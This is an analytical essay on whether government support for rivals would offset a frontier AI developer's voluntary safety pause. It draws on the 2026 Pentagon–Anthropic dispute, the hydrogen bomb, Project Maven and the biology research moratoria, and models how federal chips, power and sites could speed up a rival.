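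At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the portal whose terms had started the dispute (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Two weeks later, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report citing the BBC, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5. It had aimed to stop by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, including Maven, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir, where Claude sorted and analyzed intelligence.

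From February 27 to October 5 is 220 days, against the 180 that the Pentagon had planned. This was a fast change for such a large organization, and officials had strong political reasons to hurry. It is slow compared with the time that a pause might buy. In the earlier example, the leading company is 12 months from a dangerous capability and has a 3-month lead. If government support only starts to help the rival in month 7, it can cancel the delay only by making the rival

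3 / (12 − 7) = 0.6

or 60 percent faster, compared with 25 percent if the help had started on the first day.

The comparison is rough, because money from a new contract can arrive long before the customer has finished installing the product. Chips and electricity would also follow a different schedule from software. But the Pentagon needed seven months to stop using a product that its secretary had called a security risk, which suggests that a government is unlikely to transfer its business overnight.

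### What Anthropic lost

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Kahn reports that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue in 2026, so the agreement amounted to less than 0.6 percent of that.

Hegseth's ban on contractors was much more dangerous. Many large companies that use Claude to write software also sell to the military, as do some of Anthropic's biggest investors, including Amazon and Google. Anthropic estimated in evidence to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the ban. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug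 Administration, which had no part in the dispute.

Lin's injunction came less than a month after the ban, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's estimate was right. The government's lawyers later argued that the company had suffered little, since its valuation had risen and it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin replied that the company had suffered little because she had blocked the measures. Her injunction explains why Anthropic kept the contracts better than it explains the valuation, which had reached $380 billion in February and probably depended far more on commercial demand for Claude.

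Anthropic also gained some customers. Claude's phone app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the day after the ban. New subscribers don't help Anthropic get back onto classified networks, but they show that a public fight with the government can win a company support elsewhere. A company that paused might get some of the same goodwill, though it would have no new model to offer new subscribers.

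Caution about the designation extended beyond its legal scope. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on March 5 that it applied only where they used Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon has little reason to take even a small risk to keep one software supplier when others sell similar products. Anthropic's rivals can therefore gain private business that the designation does not formally cover.

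### What carries over to a safety pause

A pause would not have caused this dispute, because a company that stops training can keep supplying its current model on terms it has already accepted. The company would not break a contract unless it had promised upgrades, and officials would have no deadline to enforce.

Concern about a race with China also played little part. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when announcing the measures on February 27. They were angry that, as they saw it, a private company had tried to dictate to the armed forces. The case is therefore weak evidence that officials would see a pause as falling behind in a race, which is the first step in the sequence that ends with rivals speeding up.

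The episode is much better evidence for the next two steps. Officials were willing to act against a leading American developer even though this did some harm to their own operations, and they had other suppliers ready. xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms before the deadline, and OpenAI agreed on the day itself. Replacing a company that had paused should be easier, because the government would not need to remove its existing models.

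There is no evidence yet that the Pentagon work made Anthropic's rivals develop AI any faster. The July 2025 awards were small, but access to classified work may be worth more than the fees, since it brings experience, staff with security clearances and a customer that can't easily switch suppliers. These advantages help a company sell models to the government, but it isn't clear that they help it train better ones.

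A pause would be much more like the Anthropic case if the company also withdrew a model that the military was using. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon could treat the possibility of such a withdrawal as a supply-chain risk, even if the company meant well. A company that left its old models in place might still run into trouble eventually. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon needs new versions, and a paused developer cannot say when the next one will come.

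The ruling may also affect whether companies pause. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That company could still stop training without breaking any rule, but the more its business depended on the Pentagon, the more it could lose if officials objected. The companies that replaced Claude in 2026 now have more Pentagon business.

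## What happened when earlier scientists and companies held back

Long before its dispute with Anthropic, the US government dealt with other scientists and companies that held back. The hydrogen bomb is the best-known case of the government setting up a competitor to an organization that some officials thought was too slow. The government responded much more mildly when Google withdrew from a Pentagon project in 2018. Biologists twice stopped risky experiments, and the government then made rules based on their precautions.

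### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin such a program. Their chairman was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

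All eight advisers at the October meeting opposed building the hydrogen bomb. They objected mainly that its power had no upper limit and that it would mostly kill civilians. They thought it could probably be built, and the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Six of them wanted the United States to commit to never building it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought that American instruments would very probably detect a Soviet test.

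The advisers were not asking for fewer weapons overall. They recommended studying how to produce more nuclear material and putting more effort into atomic bombs for the battlefield. One of them, Lee DuBridge, also argued that the Super was a poor use of resources. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys only

1,000^(2/3) = 100

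times the area. DuBridge thought 30 atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. Each Super would use up material and reactor time that could otherwise make eight atomic bombs, so he estimated that it would be only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed.

The AEC's members were divided and told Truman that they could not settle the question themselves, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes what followed. Secretary of State Dean Acheson met Oppenheimer privately but was unconvinced, and asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm "by example". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon if the United States did not. On January 31, 1950, three months after the advisers' report,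 Truman approved the project in a seven-minute meeting. In a poll that week, 73 percent of Americans supported building the bomb and 18 percent opposed it.

The next day, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In March Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the hydrogen bomb, before anyone knew whether it would work. The fear that Fuchs had told the Soviets how to build it was probably mistaken. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) points out that he could have passed on only the wrong assumptions and unfinished calculations that the Americans had at the time.

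Officials also overestimated how close the Soviets were. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, 20 months after the United States had tested one that a plane could carry. York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. But he later acknowledged that the Soviet program had begun by 1949, so American restraint could not have kept the Soviets from starting, though it might have slowed their program or led to an agreement.

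### Whether Los Alamos was slow

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb soon complained that Los Alamos was not trying hard enough, and they blamed Oppenheimer. Lewis Strauss, a former AEC commissioner, told its chairman, Gordon Dean, that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the program. The physicist Edward Teller, the bomb's most persistent advocate, testified in 1954 that the country could have had it about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the work his moral support in 1945.

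There is some evidence that the advisers' reluctance made hiring harder. In March 1950 the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, complained about the "absence of enthusiasm" among Oppenheimer and other leading physicists, because younger ones followed their lead. Hans Bethe at first refused on moral grounds to work on the bomb, and Richard Feynman turned down an invitation to join. John Wheeler eventually moved part of the theoretical work to Princeton because too few theorists would come to New Mexico.

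But the main problem was that nobody had a workable design. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that calculations by Teller's group were wrong, and that the bomb would need far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than they had thought. Dean told Congress in November that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs. Ulam and Teller solved the problem in March 1951 by proposing to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Los Alamos tested a full-scale device, called Mike, less than 20 months later.

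Bethe denied that there had been any delay. He told the 1954 hearing that Los Alamos had no clear technical program to follow in 1950 (Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954 that stayed secret for decades, Bethe (1982) adds that the hydrogen bomb needed better atomic bombs and faster computers, which became available only around 1951. Los Alamos had cut back its fusion research in 1947, but Bethe's 1952 *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* attributes this to a lack of promising ideas and a shortage of scientists, who were busy improving atomic bombs. In a 1954 statement reprinted in Los Alamos Science (1983), Bradbury said that his staff worked a six-day week for almost three years from March 1950.

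Bethe had opposed the bomb and Bradbury ran the laboratory, so both had reasons to deny a delay, while Teller had just as strong a reason to allege one. Galison and Bernstein note a strange reversal in the dispute between Bethe and Teller. Bethe, defending Oppenheimer, credited the breakthrough to Teller's unpredictable inspiration, which more staff could not have hurried. Teller said it had grown naturally out of earlier work, so a bigger effort would have found it sooner. Nobody can test which of them was right, but Los Alamos clearly moved fast once it had a design that might work.

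The advisers' moral objections also made people distrust their technical judgment. When they raised doubts about the design in late 1950, Strauss complained that men who had opposed the bomb on principle were now looking for scientific reasons to oppose it. Ulam's calculations supported their doubts but didn't persuade Strauss. A company that paused could face the same distrust if it later told officials that a rival's model was unsafe, or that its own next model would take longer than expected.

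### The second laboratory

Teller left Los Alamos in 1951 after quarreling with Bradbury over how to run the program. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*, he later wrote to Strauss that he "could not decently argue for a second laboratory" while he worked at the first. Dean and Oppenheimer both opposed a second laboratory. Teller took his case to Congress and the Defense Department, and his strongest allies were in the Air Force. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, the acting defense secretary, also asked for a new review of the scale of the whole effort.

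The AEC gave in during the first half of 1952. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, says the traditional story of Teller's victory over a complacent AEC is partisan and incomplete, and gives much of the credit to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Lawrence already had a site at Livermore, a disused naval air station where he was building a giant particle accelerator. He also had a group of young physicists who had just measured the temperature inside a test explosion in the Pacific. The accelerator failed, but Lawrence later thought that having the site ready had saved a year or two. Dean and Oppenheimer both testified that the existing site and staff had helped change their minds.

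Livermore opened in September 1952 with a budget of $600,000 and 123 employees, about 50 of whom were still at Berkeley. Its first job was to help Los Alamos with tests and research. When its inexperienced designers tested their own weapons in 1953 and 1954, the explosions were so weak that some observers called them "fizzles". The government still kept funding the lab, and within two years of opening it had well over 1,000 employees and a budget of $14 million.

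Livermore opened too late to speed up the first hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos had finished the theoretical design of the bomb, called Mike, in June 1952. It tested Mike on November 1, 33 months after Truman's decision and two months after Livermore opened. Even if Livermore had doubled the pace of the remaining work on the day it opened, it would have saved one month.

Bethe thought the campaign for Livermore had, if anything, got in the way, because leading scientists at Los Alamos had to spend time answering Teller's charges while they were preparing the test. Bethe wrote a history of the program for Dean. He conceded that Livermore's existence might have slightly influenced one additional device and a few small tests in 1953. In a note added in 1982, he said that Livermore had since contributed greatly to nuclear weapons.

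Officials in this case saw restraint as lost ground, acted on that view, and found money and people for a second team. These are the first three steps in the sequence that would leave a paused company's rivals further ahead. The last step did not happen for the first bomb, but it did for later ones. A rival that already trains frontier models would need much less time than Livermore, which started with an empty air station and physicists who had never designed a bomb.

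### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer's opponents also targeted him personally. In the spring of 1952, several chemists wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee, and the Air Force secretary tried to keep him off it too. Truman let Oppenheimer's term expire that summer, along with those of DuBridge and James Conant, another opponent of the bomb.

The more serious attack came under the next president, Dwight Eisenhower. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing that followed, the AEC's lawyer questioned him closely about the 1949 report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes an exchange in which Oppenheimer suggested that his opposition had not been permanent, then conceded that he had signed a statement that the bomb "should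 never be produced". In late June 1954 the AEC declared him a security risk and took away his clearance.

Galison and Bernstein found that all eight witnesses against Oppenheimer at his 1954 security hearing had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But five of the bomb's supporters testified for him, and a sixth sent a letter. His left-wing past and his criticism of the Air Force's reliance on huge bombs also counted against him. Most of the others who had advised against building the hydrogen bomb suffered much less. Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the advisory committee, and Fermi helped with the bomb's calculations.

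The hearing is therefore weak evidence that officials punish everyone who urges restraint. But it shows that they can punish the most prominent person years later, after a change of president and after the government has already overruled the advice. A company that escaped retaliation in the first months of a pause could not assume it was safe.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to help analysts identify objects in drone footage. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the contract as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government. Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned, Firstpost reported. They objected to using an immature technology where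 mistakes could kill people. Google's executives replied that the work was not for offensive use and would save lives.

On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google kept working until then, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find another contractor. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to avoid other military AI contracts.

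After Google left Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Palantir, which still ran Maven in 2026, became the best known. It gained from Google's departure, but there is no sign that the government meant to reward it for continuing. The Pentagon still wanted the work done and bought it from a company willing to do it.

Google suffered no lasting exclusion. By 2025 it was supplying AI to the Pentagon again, and in 2026 it signed another major contract. Employees objected again, but Nolan (2026) found in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that they now appeared to have little leverage.

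The US government treated Google much more gently in 2018 than it treated Anthropic in 2026, although both companies objected to military uses of AI. Google let its Maven contract expire, while Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon on terms that the Pentagon had rejected. The military also depended less on Google's tools than it later did on Claude. The disputes took place under different defense secretaries too, so the contract terms may not explain the whole difference. Still, Maven is the more encouraging precedent for a company that wants to stop quietly, finish what it has promised and give its customer time to find a replacement.

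Google's withdrawal from Project Maven was not a safety pause, because Google went on developing AI as fast as before. The government lost one supplier for one project and had no reason to worry that the country's best AI company was falling behind.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have come closer to a real pause. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT. They wrote an open letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the hazards. The journal Science published the letter on July 26.

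Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The library calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It lasted about seven months, until 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safeguards under which most of the work could resume.

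Berg's group admitted in the letter that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to set up a committee that would oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. The NIH did so, and in 1976 it made the guidelines a condition of its grants. This is a hopeful precedent for a company that suspects its model is dangerous but can't prove it, because the government accepted the scientists' uncertainty as a reason to investigate.

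The scientists had also made this easy for the government. They asked for a short delay in particular experiments, proposed a way to end it, and turned to an agency that already controlled their funding. No company would have lost its lead, because there was hardly a market yet.

Even so, Berg later had doubts. By 1977 politicians and the public across the country were arguing over whether to allow the research at all. He told an interviewer that the halt had been right at the time, but that he did not know whether he would make the same choice again (Distillations). Scientists who ask for a brief pause cannot be sure it will stay brief once other people get involved.

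### The pause on altered bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

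An American advisory board read both papers before publication and at first recommended leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January 2012, amid the resulting uproar, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting about a year. In March 2012 the board changed its mind about the papers, and the journals published them in full.

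The US government, which had helped pay for both projects, used the pause to write rules. It introduced reviews of federally funded research that could be misused, and then set extra conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 more contagious. When researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, those with American funding had to wait for the new conditions before restarting. In October 2014 the government stopped funding some experiments on flu and two other viruses, a halt that lasted until December 2017.

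The researchers' restraint was less spontaneous than Berg's. The dangerous viruses already existed, the public was alarmed, and a voluntary pause may have looked better than one imposed by officials. But officials had seen the evidence themselves, so they did not need to trust the researchers' motives.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Did officials think a rival state was close? | Was a substitute ready? | Could officials check the danger? | What the US government did |
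|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1954 | Yes | Not until 1952 | Its power was clear, but only a test could show that it worked | Overruled its advisers and founded a second laboratory |
| Project Maven, 2018 | China was a general worry, but not the issue here | Yes | The dispute was over use, not a hidden danger | Used other contractors and later hired Google again |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | No, the whole field had stopped | Not yet, so it paid for research | Turned the scientists' caution into guidelines |
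| H5N1 flu, 2012 | No | No, the leading laboratories had stopped | Yes | Added reviews and conditions on funding |

These cases show that the government does not always help those who keep going, and that it sometimes intervenes when people hold back.

We cannot tell from these four cases why the government adopted the restraint in some and not in others. It did so in the two cases where nearly everyone in the field had stopped, but in those cases scientists were also doing civilian research, mostly with public money, and no rival state seemed close. Coordination might matter most, but so might one of these other factors. With four cases, a factor present in two of them has a one in six chance of matching the two good outcomes by luck. Someone who tried four unrelated factors of that kind would have about an even chance of finding at least one match (1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.52).

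Four famous cases also can't show how often each government response occurs. Historians write much more about laboratories the government founded and careers it ruined than about companies that quietly stopped something while officials did nothing.

A frontier developer that paused alone in 2026 would face some of the least favorable conditions in the table. Officials already think China is close, as they thought the Soviet Union was in 1949, and they have other suppliers ready, as they did for Maven. They also could not make the pause an industry-wide rule by attaching conditions to research grants, because private investors fund most frontier AI.

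## Whether federal help with chips, power and sites could speed a rival up

Private funding also limits what officials could do for a paused company's rivals. In the earlier example, federal help would have to make the closest rival about 25 percent faster from the first day to cancel the benefit of the pause. The US government gives AI developers a lot of help, but most of it is open to all of them and little of it is money. The chips that the paused company stopped using could help rivals more than the government does, and rivals could get those chips without the government.

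### What the government gives developers

The best-known federal announcement about AI infrastructure involved no federal money. On January 21, 2025, Trump presented Stargate at the White House, a joint venture in which OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank would build data centers, starting in Texas. The Associated Press (2025) reported an initial investment of $100 billion that could grow to $500 billion. Nover points out in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* that all of this money was private and that some came from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor.

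Trump provided publicity and promised emergency declarations to help with electricity production, according to the trade publication Fierce Sensors. He could endorse a rival in the same way the day after a pause. His endorsement might help the rival raise money, but it would not provide any chips or power.

Trump's main order on the subject is Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He told agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large data centers and for the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or if it will add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The order is not limited to particular companies, and its definition of a data center covers running finished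 models as well as training them, so a paused company would still qualify as long as it kept building. But the secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each designate other projects, which gives them some room to favor a rival.

In the same order, Trump told the Commerce Department to start offering financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output, but he provided no new money for it. Some federal lending has helped AI developers only indirectly. In November 2025, the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft had already agreed to buy the electricity. Officials could not easily redirect that power to another developer, because Microsoft has a private contract for it.

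Federal land is easier to give to a chosen company. In April 2025, the Energy Department listed 16 sites that could hold AI data centers. That July it picked four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. A year later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the department, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation. NNSA (2026) stressed that this was not a final lease. Under Trump's order, the Commerce Department has a say in which sponsors get such sites. But Amentum does not train frontier models, so it would presumably need a developer as its tenant, which could be the paused company or any of its rivals.

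Officials also decide which foreign companies may buy advanced American chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. G42 was building a data center for OpenAI, and Humain was planning one with xAI. Each approval covers a particular buyer, so officials could favor a rival by approving its foreign partner first.

The government's help in court is much harder to redirect. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department backed OpenAI against The New York Times, which had sued over the use of its articles to train models. The Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) quotes the department's view that the public benefits of such training "far outweigh any competitive harm". It was the first time the federal government had taken a position in a copyright case about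 AI training, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Government lawyers warned that rules that hold back American AI companies would "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries".

Sag (2026) explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department's argument covers the training of language models in general. If the judge accepted it, a paused company would benefit along with everyone else. But the filing shows that a few officials can quickly put the government on one company's side. Axios reported that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the patent office.

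Defense contracts, such as those the Pentagon awarded in July 2025, are the clearest example of public money that officials can move from one developer to another.

| Help | Public money? | Can officials choose the company? | Does it depend on continued scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | No | Partly, by designating projects | On new building, not on training |
| Federal land | Land rather than cash | Yes | On new building |
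| Emergency power measures | Not necessarily | Partly, project by project | On needing more power |
| Loans and grants | Yes, if agencies have funds | Yes | On new building |
| Chip export approvals | No | Yes, through its foreign partner | On new building abroad |
| Backing in court | No | Only in name | No |
| Defense contracts | Yes | Yes | Only if the contract calls for better models |
| Endorsements such as Stargate | No | Yes | In practice, yes |

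A company that paused training but kept building data centers would keep most of its federal help with chips, power and sites. If it also stopped building, it would no longer need permits and land, so it would stop benefiting from that help even if officials withdrew nothing.

### Public money next to private money

In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to them and could eventually spend up to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for almost 99 percent of that potential total. The contracts cover every kind of vendor, so frontier developers receive only part of the money.

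Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of that money is for data centers and the equipment inside them.

| Sum | Source of the money | Equivalent in the four companies' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| One Pentagon award of July 2025, at most $0.2 billion | Public | 2.4 hours |
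| Federal AI contracts, $7.2 billion committed over two and a half years | Public | 3.6 days |
| The same contracts at their maximum, $91.8 billion | Public | 46 days |
| Stargate's first stage, $100 billion | Private | 50 days |
| Stargate in full, $500 billion | Private | 250 days |

A rival without Google's income would get more out of the same federal money. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year at that rate. Suppose the paused company's rival is about that size, and that its speed rises with the square root of its computing power, because extra chips help less and less. If *C* is its present computing power and *C*′ the new amount, its speedup *s* is given by

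1 + *s* = √(*C*′ / *C*)

To become 25 percent faster, the rival would need 1.25² ≈ 1.56 times as much computing power, which would cost another $12 billion or so a year. All federal AI contracts come to about $2.9 billion a year. If agencies gave that whole sum to this rival, and it spent all of it on chips, it would have 13 percent more computing power and be 6 percent faster. Even a rival only one month behind would need to be about 8 percent faster to cancel the delay.

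The square root is a guess. If speed rose in direct proportion to computing power, the rival would be 13 percent faster, enough to cancel the delay in the one-month case but not in the three-month case. The actual gain would be far smaller, because agencies pay for work and the rival could spend only the profit on chips.

Extra money would also do little while chips and buildings are scarce. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it was short of cash. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

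Federal help could matter more if private money ran short. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to about $62 billion. Developers that have to borrow are more exposed to a shortage than Google or Microsoft. If lenders became reluctant, a federal loan guarantee worth tens of billions of dollars could help a rival far more than any existing contract.

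### How long new capacity takes

Federal help with new sites would mostly arrive too late to matter during a pause of a few months. At Savannah River, the Energy Department took 15 months to go from listing possible sites to choosing a company to negotiate with, and construction had still not started. Fitzgerald describes two Meta projects, expected to cost $41 billion, on which Meta will start paying rent in 2028 for the one in Texas and 2029 for the one in Louisiana.

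Some companies have been much faster. In 2024, xAI set up the first part of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory building. To repeat this, a rival would need a suitable building, a power supply and a large delivery of chips. The chips would probably be the hardest to get, since other developers have often ordered them years ahead.

In the earlier example, the rival reaches the dangerous capability in month 15 without help. Suppose officials approve a new data center on the day of the pause, and faster permits cut the project from 24 months to 18. The data center would open three months after the rival had reached the capability. Faster permits could speed the rival up only if it had a nearly complete project waiting for one approval. Emergency power measures could be more useful, because a finished data center without electricity could start running as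 soon as it got power.

New sites would matter more in a pause of two or three years, but the government would face local opposition to them. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against data centers on nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

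Trump's permitting order does not remove local zoning rules, and his proposal to override state AI laws would leave most state rules on data-center infrastructure in place. Building on federal land could avoid some local opposition, which may be part of its appeal.

The administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, introduced in March 2026, also limits officials' freedom to give a rival cheap electricity, because it is meant to keep new data centers from raising other customers' bills. NNSA cites the pledge as a reason for pairing the Savannah River data center with its own power plants, which would burn natural gas at first and later use nuclear energy. A rival that has to add power generation must wait for that as well as for its chips.

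### Chips that the paused company stops using

Chips that are already running avoid most of these delays, and a frontier developer has many of them. Anthropic described its contracts for computing power in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. According to figures in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it spent about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. That would leave up to $6.6 billion, or nearly three-quarters, for research and training. The split is only approximate, because Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is higher than Zinner's total.

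Many of a paused company's training chips would not reach a rival right away, because the company could use them to serve customers. In the fall of 2026, demand had outrun Anthropic's long-term supply of computing power, so it spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). During a pause, it could move customers onto its training chips and let the more expensive short-term contracts end. Rivals could then rent the chips from those contracts.

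Anthropic's largest cloud contracts would discourage it from giving up anything else. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that it owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner writes that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks them.

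But if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. This suggests the cloud companies could use the idle chips for other work and still collect Anthropic's money, unless other contract terms prevent it. Google, for instance, might train Gemini on chips Anthropic left unused. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers compete with it and might "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini.

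The most direct way to speed up a rival is through SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years for computing power, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that some of this capacity was at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5. By October the two companies had expanded their agreements to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity in December, more than its average monthly spending on computing from all suppliers that spring.

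Either company can leave these agreements by giving 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and from March for the other. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the capacity could be gone by early April for the first and the end of May for the second. If Anthropic paused, it could save $3.1 billion a month by leaving, and SpaceX could then use the chips to train Grok. SpaceX could also end the agreements itself to overtake a paused competitor, though it would lose the income.

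The same square-root assumption gives a rough estimate of how much extra chips could speed a rival up. Suppose the paused company and its rival have equal computing power, and the rival gets half of the paused company's chips after four months. The rival then has 1.5 times as much computing power and works √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as fast. It finishes its remaining 11 months of work in about 9, and so reaches the dangerous capability in month 13 instead of month 15. The paused company would have reached it in month 12 without a pause, so the pause delays the capability by one month rather than three. If the rival gets all the chips, it works 1.41 times as fast and finishes shortly before month 12, so the pause doesn't delay the capability at all.

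Both cases assume that the rival can use whatever chips it gets, but often it can't. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and building the software for this took what it called "years of significant investment". A rival that trains only on Nvidia chips could not quickly switch to Amazon's or Google's. The SpaceX capacity uses Nvidia chips, so more rivals could use it.

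None of this requires a federal decision. Officials could speed it up by allocating chips under the Defense Production Act, or by urging SpaceX to give notice, but suppliers already have commercial reasons to get idle chips back into use. A company that wanted its pause to slow the industry would therefore have to keep its chips and use them to serve more customers or do safety research.

### The cost of holding on, and the people who might leave

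Keeping the chips during a pause would be expensive. Anthropic had $70.7 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If those payments were spread evenly, about $35 billion would come due during a six-month pause. Anthropic would still earn revenue from its existing models, which brought in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, but customers might leave as competitors released better ones.

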